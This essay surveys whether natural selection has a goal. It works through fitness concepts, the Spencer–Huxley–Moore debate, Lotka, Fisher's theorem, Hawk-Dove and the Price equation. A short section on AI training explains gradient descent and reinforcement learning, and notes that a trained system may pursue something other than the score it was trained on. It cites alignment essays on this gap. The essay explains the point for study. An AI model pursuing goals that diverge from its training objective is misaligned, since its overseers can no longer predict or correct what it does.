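# Does natural selection have a goal? Evolution, future freedom and the objectives of intelligent systems

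## What it would mean for natural selection to have a goal

Natural selection is the process by which inherited traits that help their bearers survive and reproduce become more common in a population. Over a very long time, it has produced animals that learn, form expectations and choose between courses of action. The Royal Society of Biology's *Can evolution explain free will?* describes how complex brains came to hold deeper models of the world, which let animals predict further ahead, and how humans went on to reason about their own reasons. One can draw the bolder claim from this history that, because evolution made intelligent agents, the way it works may show what such agents are for, and therefore what people who build artificial ones should aim at.

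One candidate for that purpose is future freedom, the range of future states or courses of action open to an agent, which several researchers have tried to express in an equation. The physicist Alexander Wissner-Gross, who published one such equation with the mathematician Cameron Freer, described intelligence as "a process that attempts to capture future histories". According to Inside Science's *Physicist Proposes New Way To Think About Intelligence* (2013), he also suggested that the work fitted a Darwinian account of the origin of intelligence. In *Engines Of Freedom*, an essay for the website Edge, he wrote that intelligent-seeming behaviour may be the physical expression of a drive to maximise future freedom of action, and that designers should consider building machines that maximise the future freedom of humanity. Another essay, *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, begins from the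 "fundamental evolutionary imperative" to be fruitful and multiply, and asks who would not like more wealth, health, power and future options. These sources variously discuss what evolution does, what intelligent agents do, what people want and what engineers should build, and evidence about one of these may be no evidence about the others.

### Selection without foresight

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* sets out the three conditions to which the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's argument: individuals in a population differ from one another, some of the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring tend to resemble their parents in those traits. In Darwin's example, a few wolves in a population have longer legs, so they run faster, catch more prey and leave more cubs, which also have long legs.

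Suppose, for example, that one wolf in ten has long legs, and that long-legged wolves leave on average 1.2 surviving offspring for every one that the others leave. Ignoring the complications of sexual inheritance, the long-legged share of the next generation is (0.1 × 1.2) / (0.1 × 1.2 + 0.9 × 1), or about 11.8 per cent. If the advantage holds, the share passes 40 per cent after ten generations and 80 per cent after twenty. This happens without the wolves or anything else looking ahead, because each winter's hunting determines which wolves breed in the spring. If the prey changed a century later and long legs became a burden, that could not affect the earlier generations in which long legs spread.

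An eye can evolve from a light-sensitive patch in the same way, through many rounds of selection. Each improvement spreads because it helps the organisms that have it at the time, not because it will eventually lead to an eye. Selection also doesn't always make one type replace the others. If each of two types does better when it is the rarer one, the population can settle at a stable mixture, where selection continues but the proportions no longer change.

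English makes it hard to describe evolution without implying purpose. Scientific American's *The Urgency of Agency* notes that people readily say organisms "plan" for seasonal change and future options, even though the instincts involved exist only because the alternatives lowered the chances of passing on genes.

### Fitness: absolute, relative and inclusive

Fitness is the expected number of copies or offspring that a type leaves, usually in comparison with its rivals. It has to be the expected number because, if fitness meant the number of offspring an animal happened to have, "the fitter leave more offspring" would be true by definition and would explain nothing. One proposed way to avoid this circularity is to define fitness as success in solving the design problems that an environment sets. But according to another entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "design problem" is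 either a metaphor or another way of referring to leaving more descendants, in which case the definition is still circular.

Absolute fitness is the expected number of surviving offspring over one full life cycle. Smith, Doulcier and colleagues (2026), in *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models*, show that higher absolute fitness does not guarantee that a type will survive. In a population of constant size, where the ordinary type has an absolute fitness of 1, a new mutant with a fitness of 1 + *s* escapes early extinction with a probability of only about 2*s*, if *s* is small and under a standard assumption about chance variation in family size. A mutation that increases offspring by one per cent therefore disappears about 98 times in 100.

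Relative fitness compares types within a population. If a type makes up a share *p* of the population and has relative fitness *w*, and the population's average is *w̄*, then its expected share in the next generation is *pw/w̄*, as in the wolf calculation above. The same ratio of 1.2 to 1 could arise if long-legged wolves left 0.6 surviving offspring each and the others left 0.5. Long legs would then spread just as fast, even though the population was heading for extinction. *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments* points out that questions about extinction require absolute fitness.

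Even absolute fitness depends on whether it is measured per lifetime or per unit of time. Suppose individuals of one type give birth at a rate of 0.2 per unit of time and die at a rate of 0.1. Each has two offspring per lifetime on average (0.2 / 0.1), and the type grows at a rate of 0.1 per unit of time (0.2 − 0.1). A second type with double both rates also averages two offspring per lifetime, but it grows twice as fast. After a disaster that empties the habitat, the second type's share of the population increases, even though both types have the same number of offspring per lifetime. Anyone who says that selection "raises fitness" therefore needs to specify which measure they mean. Smith and colleagues use these measures to ask which strategies tend to evolve, and do not claim that selection maximises any of them.

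Inclusive fitness also counts a trait's effects on relatives. The biologist W. D. Hamilton, who devised it, started with an individual's own reproduction, removed whatever was due to help or harm from others, and added the individual's effects on its neighbours' reproduction, each weighted by relatedness. Relatedness measures genetic similarity. *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design* gives it as 1 to oneself and 0 to a random member of the population. For full sisters in most animals, it is one half.

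Suppose a female would raise four young if she neither gave nor received help. A neighbour's help lets her raise one more. She then helps her sister, which means she raises one fewer herself and her sister raises three more. Her personal fitness is 4 + 1 − 1 = 4. Her inclusive fitness leaves out the extra offspring due to the neighbour and counts half of her sister's extra offspring, so it is 4 − 1 + (½ × 3) = 4.5. Helping her sister therefore raises her inclusive fitness from 4 to 4.5, although it leaves her with fewer young of her own.

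This bookkeeping makes sense only if the effects can be added together and each can be attributed to a single actor. Birch (2017), in *The inclusive fitness controversy*, thinks real populations are unlikely to meet those conditions exactly but come close under a certain kind of weak selection.

### Four senses of "goal"

Suppose the familiar story about the human taste for sugar is true. Some of our distant ancestors liked sweet things more than others did. Because sweet fruit is rich in energy, those with the stronger liking ate better, left slightly more children, and passed the liking on. The question of what the goal is in this story has at least four answers.

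A "goal" may mean **a quantity that the process raises**. In the story, that quantity is the share of people who have the taste. Whether selection also raises something more general, such as average fitness, in every case or under stated conditions is a question for mathematics and measurement. But a process can push a quantity in one direction without aiming at anything. A marble released inside a bowl loses height until it rests at the bottom, and philosophers who try to define goal-directed processes think a definition fails if it includes the marble. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, takes Darwinism to rule out evolution being a goal-directed process, but adds that evolution's products may still behave in goal-directed ways.

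The goal of natural selection could instead mean **what organisms look designed for**. Biologists say that the taste for sugar is for finding energy-rich food, which in turn serves the organism's fitness. Gardner (2017), in *The purpose of adaptation*, argues that natural selection leads organisms to appear designed to maximise their fitness, or their inclusive fitness where relatives interact. He does not mean that they succeed, since even a broken watch looks designed to tell the time.

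Biologists often describe the whole organism as an agent, saying for example that worker honeybees eat eggs laid by other workers because they "want" the queen's offspring reared instead. A bee's nervous system is too simple for such wants, but Okasha defends this way of speaking as a useful fiction, provided that the organism's traits serve one overall end. Sometimes they do not. In one species of fruit fly, males with a certain form of the X chromosome make no sperm that carry a Y. These males produce far fewer working sperm, yet the trait evolved because it benefits the X chromosome itself. An ant infected with a liver fluke climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep may eat it, which the fluke needs to complete its life cycle. In such cases, there are two conflicting answers to the question of what the animal is designed to do.

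A third meaning is **what an organism itself pursues**. The person reaching for a cake wants something sweet. She need not want energy, let alone descendants, and a sweetener without calories can satisfy her without supplying the energy that the taste for sweetness evolved to secure. Freshwater plankton move up and down through the water each day, and experiments with artificial light show that this movement follows light intensity. The philosopher Larry Wright used this example to argue that a behaviour's goal can differ from its function. Wright thought the benefit was a steady oxygen supply; Okasha thinks it is more likely to be something else that varies with light, such as safety from predators.

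Finding out what an animal pursues therefore requires studying the animal. The psychologist Anthony Dickinson proposed a test with rats that had learned to press a lever for a reward. After this training, conditioning makes the reward unattractive to the rat. If the rat then stops pressing, the reward had been its goal, and if it keeps pressing, the pressing is a habit. An animal's behaviour can also look more planned than it is. *Portia* spiders take long detours towards their prey, even losing sight of it on the way, as if following a planned route, but experiments found that they steer at each moment by a simple rule based on whether they see horizontal lines.

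Finally, a goal may be **what anyone ought to pursue**. Whether the person should eat the cake depends on her teeth, health and pleasure, and perhaps on who else wants it. Even if she knew the whole evolutionary history of her taste, she would still have to decide whether she should eat it.

The answers can also change independently. If the same person moves from a forest with little ripe fruit to a city full of sweet shops, she still wants sweet things. The history of that taste is unchanged, so on Gardner's kind of account it is still for finding energy. But the taste may no longer increase the number of children she has, in which case selection has stopped making it more common. Her doctor may also have good reason to tell her to resist it.

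Replacing sugar with future freedom gives four separate claims. The first is that selection widens the options open to organisms or their descendants. This is a claim about populations, and one could test it by measuring options across generations. The second is that organisms look built to keep their options open. This is a claim about adaptation, and it competes with the simpler idea that they look built to leave offspring, by whatever means. The third is that animals or people seek options for their own sake. Testing this requires experiments like Dickinson's, which could separate a wish for options from a wish for the food or safety that options bring. The fourth is that someone ought to preserve options, and anyone who makes this claim has to specify whose options and what may be given up to preserve them. The Edge essay makes a claim of this fourth kind when it advises, on grounds of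 safety, that machines should maximise humanity's freedom of action rather than their own. A reader could accept that advice while doubting everything the essay says about the nature of intelligence, or the reverse.

### Objective functions and how AI systems learn

In engineering, "objective" usually refers to an objective function, a rule that gives every candidate solution a number so that a search can look for high-scoring ones. Where low numbers are better, engineers call it a loss. A biologist may likewise write fitness as a function of, say, leg length, work out which length would be best, and compare the answer with real animals. Gardner defends this method as a way of making testable predictions, even though nobody believes that organisms are perfect. The function is part of the researcher's model, and the animals don't compute it. When an AI system is trained, however, a computer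 does calculate the number, and the result changes the system.

Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. These are usually set by gradient descent, which adjusts them to reduce a number called the loss. For a language model that predicts the next word of a text, the loss is low if the model gave the true next word a high probability. On the usual logarithmic scale, a probability of 0.10 gives a loss of 2.30, and a probability of 0.12 gives a loss of 2.12. The training program calculates how a slight change in each parameter would alter the loss, and these slopes together form the gradient. The program then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, θ → θ − η∇L, where θ stands for the parameters, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient and η for the size of the step.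 It repeats this over an enormous number of examples. Reinforcement learning is used for tasks with no correct answer to copy. The system tries actions, such as moves in a game or whole replies to a question, and each attempt receives a reward, a number that may come from the score of the game, an automatic test, or a second model that has learned to predict people's judgements. The program adjusts the parameters to make actions with better-than-usual rewards more probable, often using a gradient again.

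A network can score well on its loss or reward without representing that number, so what the trained system pursues can differ from the score that training improves, as with the taste for sugar. People disagree about how far the comparison with evolution holds. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* treats natural selection as an optimiser whose function is something like a count of gene copies, while *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* stresses that engineers, unlike nature, can hold the selection criterion constant.

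## 1851 to 1930: evolution read as progress, and Fisher's theorem

### Spencer's case for progress

The belief that evolution shows people what to aim at is older than the theory of natural selection. The English philosopher Herbert Spencer argued in *Social Statics* (1851), eight years before Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, that a law of life was carrying humanity towards perfection. He began by claiming that all evil results from a mismatch between a living thing's constitution and its conditions. His examples included a shrub sickening in poor soil, headaches, a mother's grief for her lost child and an emigrant's homesickness.

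He then claimed that living things always change in ways that reduce the mismatch. A faculty grows when circumstances demand more than it can do, and shrinks when they leave it idle. A blacksmith's arm grows large with work. Greyhounds taken to the high plateaus of the Andes at first failed in the chase, but after some generations their descendants had better lungs. Spencer reasoned that if this goes on for long enough, every excess and deficiency must disappear.

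Spencer thought human beings were still partly adapted to an earlier way of life, in which their ancestors were predators who needed to sacrifice the welfare of others to their own. Growing numbers then forced people to live together, which requires each person to have only desires he can satisfy without stopping others from satisfying theirs. He attributed crime, war and dishonest trading to this earlier adaptation, and expected them to fade as people adapted to social life. "Progress, therefore, is not an accident, but a necessity", he wrote, and he considered the eventual perfection of humanity as certain as the death of every person.

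Spencer took happiness to be the Creator's purpose. He thought people should find out the fixed conditions on which happiness depends and train themselves to meet them, rather than calculate which acts would produce the most of it, because they would calculate badly. He listed four conditions. Each person must be able to find complete happiness without reducing other people's room to act, which he called justice. People must also avoid making one another unhappy in other ways, take pleasure in one another's pleasure, and look after their own happiness. On this view, people would become adapted to social life and reach the greatest happiness at the same time.

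In 1851 Spencer described faculties growing through exercise, which is not natural selection. A blacksmith's arm grows with use, but his children do not inherit the result. Under natural selection, a faculty becomes more common only if those who have more of it leave more offspring, however much society may need it. An undetected cheat in an honest community may do as well as his neighbours or better, so selection need not produce the restraint that the community requires. Being adapted to one's conditions also does not mean being happy in them. Spencer's own examples of adaptation include the opium eater, whose body gradually becomes able to tolerate larger doses.

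During the 1850s Spencer gave evolution a second direction, towards complexity. According to the biographical article *Herbert Spencer*, he regarded all organic development as a change from homogeneity to heterogeneity. A fertilised egg, for example, is much the same throughout but grows into an adult with a heart, bones and nerves. His essay "Progress: Its Law and Cause" (1857) extended this pattern to the solar system, to languages and to societies, in which people who once all did the same work come to specialise in different trades.

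By the time of *The Data of Ethics* (1879), Spencer could draw on Darwin and had coined the phrase "survival of the fittest". He now ranked conduct by how far it had evolved, which he measured by the quantity of life it secured, in breadth as well as length. An oyster safe in its shell may outlive a cuttlefish, but the cuttlefish does far more during its life. Spencer considered conduct most evolved when people lived close together without injuring one another and also helped one another. According to an 1880 review in The Spectator, he concluded that people call relatively more evolved conduct "good" and less evolved conduct "bad".

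Spencer held that more life is better only if life is worth living, meaning that it brings more agreeable feeling than disagreeable. He thought that optimists and pessimists both accepted this test and disagreed only about the result.

### Huxley's reply: the gardener and the weeds

Spencer also used evolution as a model for politics. According to *Jungle versus Garden*, an account of his dispute with the biologist T. H. Huxley, he reasoned that because no government interferes with competition among other living things, none should interfere with competition among people. Huxley, Darwin's best-known defender, opposed Spencer in print from 1871 and gave his fullest answer in an Oxford lecture, *Evolution and Ethics* (1893). There he argued that the "ethics of evolution" contained two mistakes.

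One was to suppose that explaining where moral feelings came from also justifies them. Huxley thought it likely that moral feelings had evolved, but so had immoral ones, and "the thief and the murderer follow nature just as much as the philanthropist." The fact that kindness evolved is therefore no reason to prefer it to cruelty. Likewise, biologists might one day explain how the sense of beauty evolved, but their explanation would not make anything more or less beautiful.

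The other mistake was to take "fittest" to mean "best". Which organisms are fittest depends on the conditions. Huxley said that if the northern hemisphere cooled again, the survivors might be smaller and simpler plants, until only lichens, diatoms and the microscopic organisms that colour snow red were left. If it grew hotter, the Thames valley might suit only the animals of a tropical jungle. In each case, the survivors would be the fittest in the only sense the theory allows. The cooling example also counts against a general tendency towards complexity, because the same process that produced complex organisms would be replacing them with simple ones.

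Huxley called the whole course of natural change the "cosmic process", which includes the struggle for existence among living things. He argued that social progress means checking this process at every step and replacing it with another. In the struggle, people gain by pushing others aside, whereas moral conduct means restraining oneself and helping others, with the aim of "the fitting of as many as possible to survive". Laws exist partly to hold the struggle back. Huxley thought people would have to combat the cosmic process for as long as the world lasted, because they had inherited their instincts from millions of years of it. He still had some hope of changing those instincts, since people had already used their intelligence to turn a relative of the wolf into a sheepdog.

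In the same month, The Spectator objected that evolution must have produced moral law just as it produced the falcon's beak and the wolf's teeth. If so, it argued, morality is part of the cosmic process and cannot oppose it, and Huxley should have written "modifying" instead of "combating".

Huxley addressed this kind of objection in the Prolegomena, an introduction he added in 1894. He described a patch of ground near his house that someone had walled off and made into a garden three or four years earlier. The gardener's energy and intelligence are products of nature too, but if he stopped work, animals would trample the beds, native weeds would choke the imported plants, and in a century or two little would remain except the foundations of the wall. Two results of one natural process can oppose each other, as rival weeds do on any hillside, and Huxley wrote that he was "sorry for logic"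 if it ruled this out.

The objection is a fair criticism of some of the lecture's language, which makes nature and morality sound like two separate powers, but it does not weaken the argument about thieves and philanthropists. If evolution produced everything in human life, including the moral law and the thief, we cannot judge whether something is good from the fact that evolution produced it.

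The garden also shows that selection can work without a struggle for existence. The gardener gives every plant enough room and food, protects it from frost, and keeps the seed of the varieties he likes. Breeders turned wild kale into cabbage this way. This selection has a goal, because the person doing it has an ideal of use or beauty. On the open downs outside the wall, plants also vary and some leave more seed than others, but nobody selects them to meet an ideal.

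### Moore's reply: the missing step

Huxley did not address one possible defence of Spencer, that "better" simply means "more evolved". If so, nobody would need to show that the two go together. The philosopher G. E. Moore attacked this defence in the chapter *Naturalistic Ethics* of his *Principia Ethica* (1903). He criticised the doctrine that the course of evolution, by showing the direction in which people are developing, "thereby and for that reason" shows the direction in which they ought to develop.

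Moore read Darwin's theory as an explanation of how certain causes produce certain biological effects, not as a standard for whether those effects are good. On his reading, "survival of the fittest" means only the survival of those fittest to survive. Like Huxley, he pointed out that a cooling earth might favour a species that people consider far lower than themselves. He also noted how easily Europeans took their expansion as proof of their superiority over the North American Indians, when it showed only that "We can kill them more easily than they can kill us."

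Moore then looked for the place in *The Data of Ethics* where Spencer moves from facts about evolution to conclusions about morality. Spencer argues at length that certain kinds of conduct are more evolved, then announces that conduct gains "ethical sanction" in proportion to how peaceful and co-operative it is. Moore found no argument between these two claims that more evolved conduct is better. It might be, but that has to be shown, and Moore concluded that Spencer had half-consciously treated "more evolved" and "better" as meaning the same thing. This was a case of what Moore called the naturalistic fallacy, the mistake of identifying goodness with some other property.

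Moore's main argument against such identifications is now called the open-question argument (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Moore's Moral Philosophy*). One can know that a way of behaving is more evolved and still sensibly ask whether it is good. If "more evolved" and "good" meant the same thing, the question would be as empty as asking whether a bachelor is unmarried. Later philosophers replied that an open question shows at most that two expressions differ in meaning, and they may still refer to the same thing. People could once sensibly ask whether water was H₂O, although it is. But chemists had to provide evidence for that. Someone who says that goodness is the same thing as a high degree of evolution needs evidence too, and Spencer's chapters on the evolution of conduct contain none.

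Moore admitted that Spencer was a poor example of the pure fallacy, because Spencer's more considered view was that pleasure is the only good and evolution merely a guide to getting it. That view requires proof that more evolved conduct always brings more pleasure. Spencer thought it enough to show that evolution produces more life and that life contains more pleasure than pain, but Moore showed that it is not. Suppose that one way of living gives a community 1,000 years of life in total, each with a balance of five units of pleasure, and another gives it 3,000 years with a balance of one unit each. The second provides more life but only 3,000 units of pleasure, against 5,000 for the first. If pleasure is the only good, the community should choose the first, which is less evolved by Spencer's measure. To prefer the second, Spencer would have to value life apart from the pleasure in it, which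 contradicts his claim that pleasure is the ultimate aim.

Moore's theory that goodness is a simple, indefinable property remains disputed, but the gap he found in Spencer's argument does not depend on that theory. A conclusion about what is better needs at least one premise about value, and the record of evolution contains none. Neither Moore nor Huxley showed that evolution lacks a direction. A process may steadily increase some quantity whether or not that quantity is worth having. Between 1922 and 1930, two scientists proposed quantities that were, at least in principle, measurable.

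### Lotka's proposal: more energy through living things

In his 1922 paper "Contribution to the Energetics of Evolution", the American physical chemist and mathematician Alfred Lotka built on a remark by the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann that living things struggle above all for available energy, meaning energy that can still do work. Plants take this energy from sunlight, and animals take it from plants or from one another. An organism that captures more of it and uses it to survive and breed has an advantage over its rivals.

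Lotka then asked what happens to the living world as a whole. If a lot of light in a meadow reaches bare soil, a new variety of grass that can grow in the bare patches will spread. Because it uses light that no other plant was catching, it grows without taking from the others, and the meadow ends up with more living matter and more energy passing through it. Lotka concluded that natural selection tends to increase the total mass of living things, the rate at which matter circulates through them, and the total flow of energy.

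He said this holds only if there is matter and available energy that organisms are not yet using. If the grass already catches all the light, a new variety can spread only by taking light from others or by using its share more efficiently, and the total energy flow need not rise. He also warned against concluding that evolution makes the energy flow as large as it could be, because selection can favour only varieties that have arisen, and physical limits rule out many others.

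Lotka's proposal concerns the total energy flow through a community, so a smaller flow through one organism does not refute it. Some cave fish have lost their eyes and so save the energy that eyes consume, but that energy may support more fish. In a cave with little food, the proposal's condition that usable energy is left unused may not hold anyway. Evidence against Lotka would have to come from a community with usable energy to spare, in which a new type spread by natural selection and the total flow fell and stayed lower. A plant that poisoned the soil around it could in principle have this effect. It might outcompete its neighbours by killing their seedlings, while leaving bare the ground they would have covered. Some bacteria do release toxins that kill competing strains, but researchers would have to measure whether this lowers the total flow in a given place. They would also have to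 decide beforehand which energy counts as usable. Otherwise a defender of the principle could explain away any fall by saying that the unused energy was never available.

Even if Lotka was right, his principle would not support Spencer's ethics. An algal bloom in a polluted lake can capture a lot of sunlight, but the fish may suffocate when the algae die and rot.

### Fisher's theorem

The English statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher thought that selection raises fitness itself. In his book *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection* (1930), he argued that fitness increases at a rate equal to the genetic variance in fitness, and he called this the fundamental theorem of natural selection. Variance measures how much the members of a population differ, and is the average of their squared differences from the mean.

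Fisher had sexually reproducing organisms in mind, and for them the theorem has to be stated carefully. It is much easier to derive for organisms that reproduce asexually and always have offspring of their own type. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, gives a version for such organisms that describes the change from one generation to the next.

As before, *p* is a type's share of the population and *w* its fitness, here the average number of offspring per member. The mean fitness is then

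*w̄* = Σ *pw*

The sign Σ means "add up over all the types". After one round of reproduction, a type's new share is *pw*/*w̄*, the same rule that gave the spread of long-legged wolves. To find the new mean fitness, multiply each type's new share by its fitness and add up:

new mean = Σ (*pw*/*w̄*) × *w* = (Σ *pw*²) / *w̄*

Subtracting the old mean gives the change:

new mean − *w̄* = (Σ *pw*² − *w̄*²) / *w̄*

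The expression in brackets is the average of the squared fitnesses minus the square of the average fitness, which is another way of writing the variance. So

rise in mean fitness = variance in fitness / mean fitness

A variance is an average of squares, so it cannot be negative. Mean fitness therefore rises whenever the types present differ in fitness, and otherwise stays the same. If growth is continuous and each type's fitness is its growth rate, the division by the mean drops out. Mean fitness then rises at a rate equal to the variance, which is closer to how Fisher put it.

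If two equally common types have fitnesses of 1 and 2, the mean fitness is 1.5. Each type differs from the mean by 0.5, so the variance is 0.25, and the formula gives a rise of 0.25/1.5, or about 0.17, to a new mean of about 1.67. Counting offspring gives the same result. For every 100 members of each type, the next generation has 100 of the first type and 200 of the second, so its mean fitness is (100 × 1 + 200 × 2)/300, or about 1.67. The table follows this population through later generations.

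| Generation | Share of the fitter type | Mean fitness | Variance | Rise to the next generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.50 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 67% | 1.67 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 80% | 1.80 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 89% | 1.89 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The rises get smaller because selection uses up the variation it acts on. As the less fit type disappears, the variance approaches zero and the mean approaches 2. The mean cannot pass 2, because without mutation nothing fitter can appear. In Harris's version, too, the population ends up with the highest fitness present at the start, which may be far below what some other organism could have achieved. The wolf example shows an early stage, when the fitter type is still rare. If one wolf in ten has long legs and a fitness of 1.2, against 1 for the others, the variance is only 0.0036, and mean fitness rises in one generation from 1.02 to a little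 under 1.024.

The theorem seemed to give a quantity that natural selection always raises and a formula for how fast it rises. The result follows from counting offspring, so it needed no foresight in nature and no Creator with a purpose. Fisher compared it with the second law of thermodynamics, under which the entropy of an isolated physical system does not decrease. Both laws describe large collections, whatever their individual members are like, and in both a measurable quantity goes up.

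He also listed differences between the two, including that species can become extinct and that fitness is different in each kind of organism, whereas entropy means the same in every physical system. An oak and a tapeworm may have the same fitness by very different means. The theorem therefore does not support Spencer's view that evolution leads to complexity or happiness, and it could also hold for the lichens that survive in Huxley's frozen hemisphere.

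The derivation also relied on several assumptions. The rule for the new shares requires offspring to be of the same type as their parents, which rules out mutation and the reshuffling of genes in sexual reproduction, through which two fit parents can have a less fit child. It treats the expected number of offspring as the actual number, which is nearly correct in a very large population but can be badly wrong in a small one, where the fitter type may die out by chance. The rule also assumes that no parents survive alongside their offspring. The calculation used the same values of *w* for the old and new means, so each type's fitness must stay constant, though harder winters, crowding or an increase in the type's own numbers could change it. When such assumptions fail, selection can continue while mean fitness falls. In 1972 the theorist George Price argued that Fisher had meant something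 narrower from the start.

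## 1964 to 2024: when selection maximises fitness and when it does not

### Wright's landscape and Moran's counterexample

Many biologists took Fisher's theorem to mean that natural selection steadily makes populations fitter. They often pictured this with the adaptive landscape, a metaphor that the American geneticist Sewall Wright introduced in 1932. Each point on the landscape represents a possible genetic make-up of a population, and its height is the population's mean fitness. Selection pushes the population uphill until it reaches a peak, which may not be the highest.

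Fisher rejected this picture, although Wright cited Fisher's theorem to support it. As Frank and Slatkin (1992) recount in *Fisher's Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, Fisher objected that selection acts on individuals and is not governed by the average condition of their species. He also pointed out that if fitness means growth rate, its average has to stay close to zero, because a species that kept growing would overrun the world and one that kept shrinking would die out.

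Populations climb the landscape under some conditions. According to Birch (2016), in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, mean fitness reliably rises if it depends on a single gene, each genetic type has a constant fitness, mating is random, and the types differ only in their chances of survival. In 1964 the Australian statistician Patrick Moran studied the case of two genes. Deakin (1973), in *The Effect of Epistasis in the Standard Two-Locus Model*, reports Moran's findings that the frequencies of each gene's versions do not determine mean fitness, that the states in which a population stops changing are not, in general, peaks, and that mean fitness may fall from one generation to the next.

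Sexual reproduction can lower a population's mean fitness by breaking up combinations of genes that work well together. For a simpler example than Moran's, suppose an alga carries one copy of each gene, and two of its genes make the two halves of a protein. Each half comes in an old and a new version. Algae with matching halves have a fitness of 1, and algae with one old and one new half have a fitness of 0.5. At the start, half the population has two old halves and half has two new ones, so every alga has a fitness of 1. They then mate at random. Half the matings are between an alga with two old halves and an alga with two new ones, and if the genes lie on different chromosomes, half the offspring of those matings are mismatched. A quarter of the next generation therefore has a fitness of 0.5, and mean fitness falls from 1 to 0.875.

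Selection now acts against the mismatched algae, which leave half as many offspring as the others. But mating produces new mismatches, and mean fitness falls further in the next generation, to about 0.84. The old and new versions of each gene are still exactly as common as they were at the start.

A population's mean fitness can go up and down even while its average trait value moves steadily towards the best one. Hastings (1987) showed this in *Monotonic Change of the Mean Phenotype in Two-Locus Models*, using a model of a trait for which an intermediate value is best, as might be true of a bird's body size. Mean fitness does not rise steadily in the model because it also depends on how widely individuals vary around the average.

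None of this proves that mean fitness often falls. Ewens (1976), in *Remarks on the Evolutionary Effect of Natural Selection*, thought that mean fitness might well rise in the great majority of interesting cases. But no general theorem guarantees that it will, so anyone who relies on it rising in a particular population needs evidence about that population.

### Hawks and doves

Mean fitness can also fall among organisms that always breed true, if the fitness of each depends on what the others do. The standard example, Hawk-Dove, is a simplified version of the animal contests that the biologist John Maynard Smith and George Price analysed in 1973. Two animals compete for a resource worth 2 units of fitness. A hawk fights until it wins or is injured, which lowers its fitness by 4. A dove makes threatening displays but retreats if attacked. Two hawks each have an even chance of gaining 2 or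 losing 4, so they average −1. Two doves each get the resource half the time, so they average 1. The table shows the average change in an animal's fitness from one contest.

| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −1 | 2 |
| Dove | 0 | 1 |

In a population of doves, everyone averages 1. A single hawk meets only doves and gains 2 each time, so hawks spread. As they spread, they meet each other more often. If hawks make up a share *p* of the population, a hawk averages 2 − 3*p* and a dove averages 1 − *p*. These averages are equal when *p* is one half, and hawks stop spreading at that point.

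The population average is 1 − 2*p*², which falls with every increase in hawks. It is 0.98 when one animal in ten is a hawk, 0.82 when three in ten are, and 0.5 when half are. All the animals would do better if they were all doves, but selection moves the population away from that state and keeps it away. Mutation and the reshuffling of genes play no part in this fall, so natural selection does not always raise average fitness, even when nothing else is changing the population.

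In the mixed population, each animal still does as well as it can, given the strategies of the others. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium. Birch notes that mean fitness is rarely at its highest in a Nash equilibrium and is sometimes at its lowest. In *Formal Darwinism*, Sarkar doubts that selection of this kind maximises any quantity closely related to fitness.

In some models, selection even leads a population to the worst available trait. Suppose birds' beaks evolve towards a medium size because medium seeds are the most plentiful. Once nearly all birds have medium beaks, competition for medium seeds may be so severe that birds with slightly larger or smaller beaks do better. The population is then at a fitness minimum, and it may split into large-beaked and small-beaked groups.

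### The Price equation

George Price was an American theorist who had taught himself population genetics in London. In 1970 he published an equation that covers all these cases, because it divides any change in a population's average into two parts. In the notation of the last section, with *z* for the trait and Δ*z* for the difference between a parent's trait and the average among its offspring, it is

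change in the mean of *z* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄* + E(*w*Δ*z*) / *w̄*

The first part is the selection term. Cov(*w*, *z*) is the covariance of fitness and the trait, which is positive if individuals with more of the trait tend to leave more offspring. The second part is the transmission term, where E means "the average of". It is the average difference in the trait between parents and their offspring, giving more weight to parents with more offspring.

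Suppose half the fish in a lake are 10 cm long and leave one offspring each, and half are 20 cm long and leave three. The mean length is 15 cm and the mean fitness is 2. The long fish are above both means, and the short fish below both, by 5 cm in length and 1 in fitness, so the covariance is 5. Dividing by the mean fitness gives a selection term of 2.5 cm. If offspring had exactly their parents' length, the next generation would average 17.5 cm. But suppose the long fish often pass on mutations that stunt growth, so their young average only 16 cm, while the short fish have young of their own length. The average of *w*Δ*z* is then (1 × 0 + 3 × −4)/2 = −6, and dividing by the mean fitness gives a transmission term of −3 cm. The mean length falls to 14.5 cm, even though long fish leave three times as many young.

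When the trait is fitness itself, its covariance with fitness is its variance, so the selection term becomes the variance in fitness divided by mean fitness. This is the whole of Fisher's theorem in the simple case where offspring have the same fitness as their parents. The transmission term contains every reason why their fitness might differ. One is mutation, whose contribution Harris expects to be negative in living things because most mutations are harmful. Another is the reshuffling of genes, which lowers mean fitness by about 0.09 in the second generation of algae, while selection raises it by about 0.05. A third is that conditions can change between generations, as when a young hawk grows up among more hawks than its parents did.

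The equation follows from the definitions of its terms. It therefore holds for any organisms and traits, but it makes no predictions until someone supplies the covariance and the differences between parents and offspring.

### Price's reading of Fisher

Fisher claimed that his theorem was exact, even though he knew that mean fitness could fall and had constructed an example himself. To explain this, Price proposed in 1972 that Fisher was describing only one part of the change in mean fitness and had classed the rest as environmental.

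To find that part, Fisher used what he called the average effect of a gene variant. Informally, this is the average change in fitness if one could pick individuals at random and give each an extra copy of that variant in place of another. Let *P* be the frequency of a variant and *β* its average effect, worked out so that the effects of the two copies in each individual add up to its fitness as nearly as possible. Let *P′* and *β′* be their values a generation later. Then, for a single gene of which everyone has two copies,

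mean fitness now = 2 Σ *Pβ*

mean fitness in the next generation = 2 Σ *P′β′*

Fisher's partial change = 2 Σ (*P′* − *P*)*β*

The partial change is the change that would have occurred if gene frequencies had moved as they did but every average effect had stayed the same. In the version of the theorem for non-overlapping generations, it equals the additive genetic variance in fitness divided by mean fitness. Additive genetic variance is the part of the variation in fitness that comes from adding up the average effects of genes.

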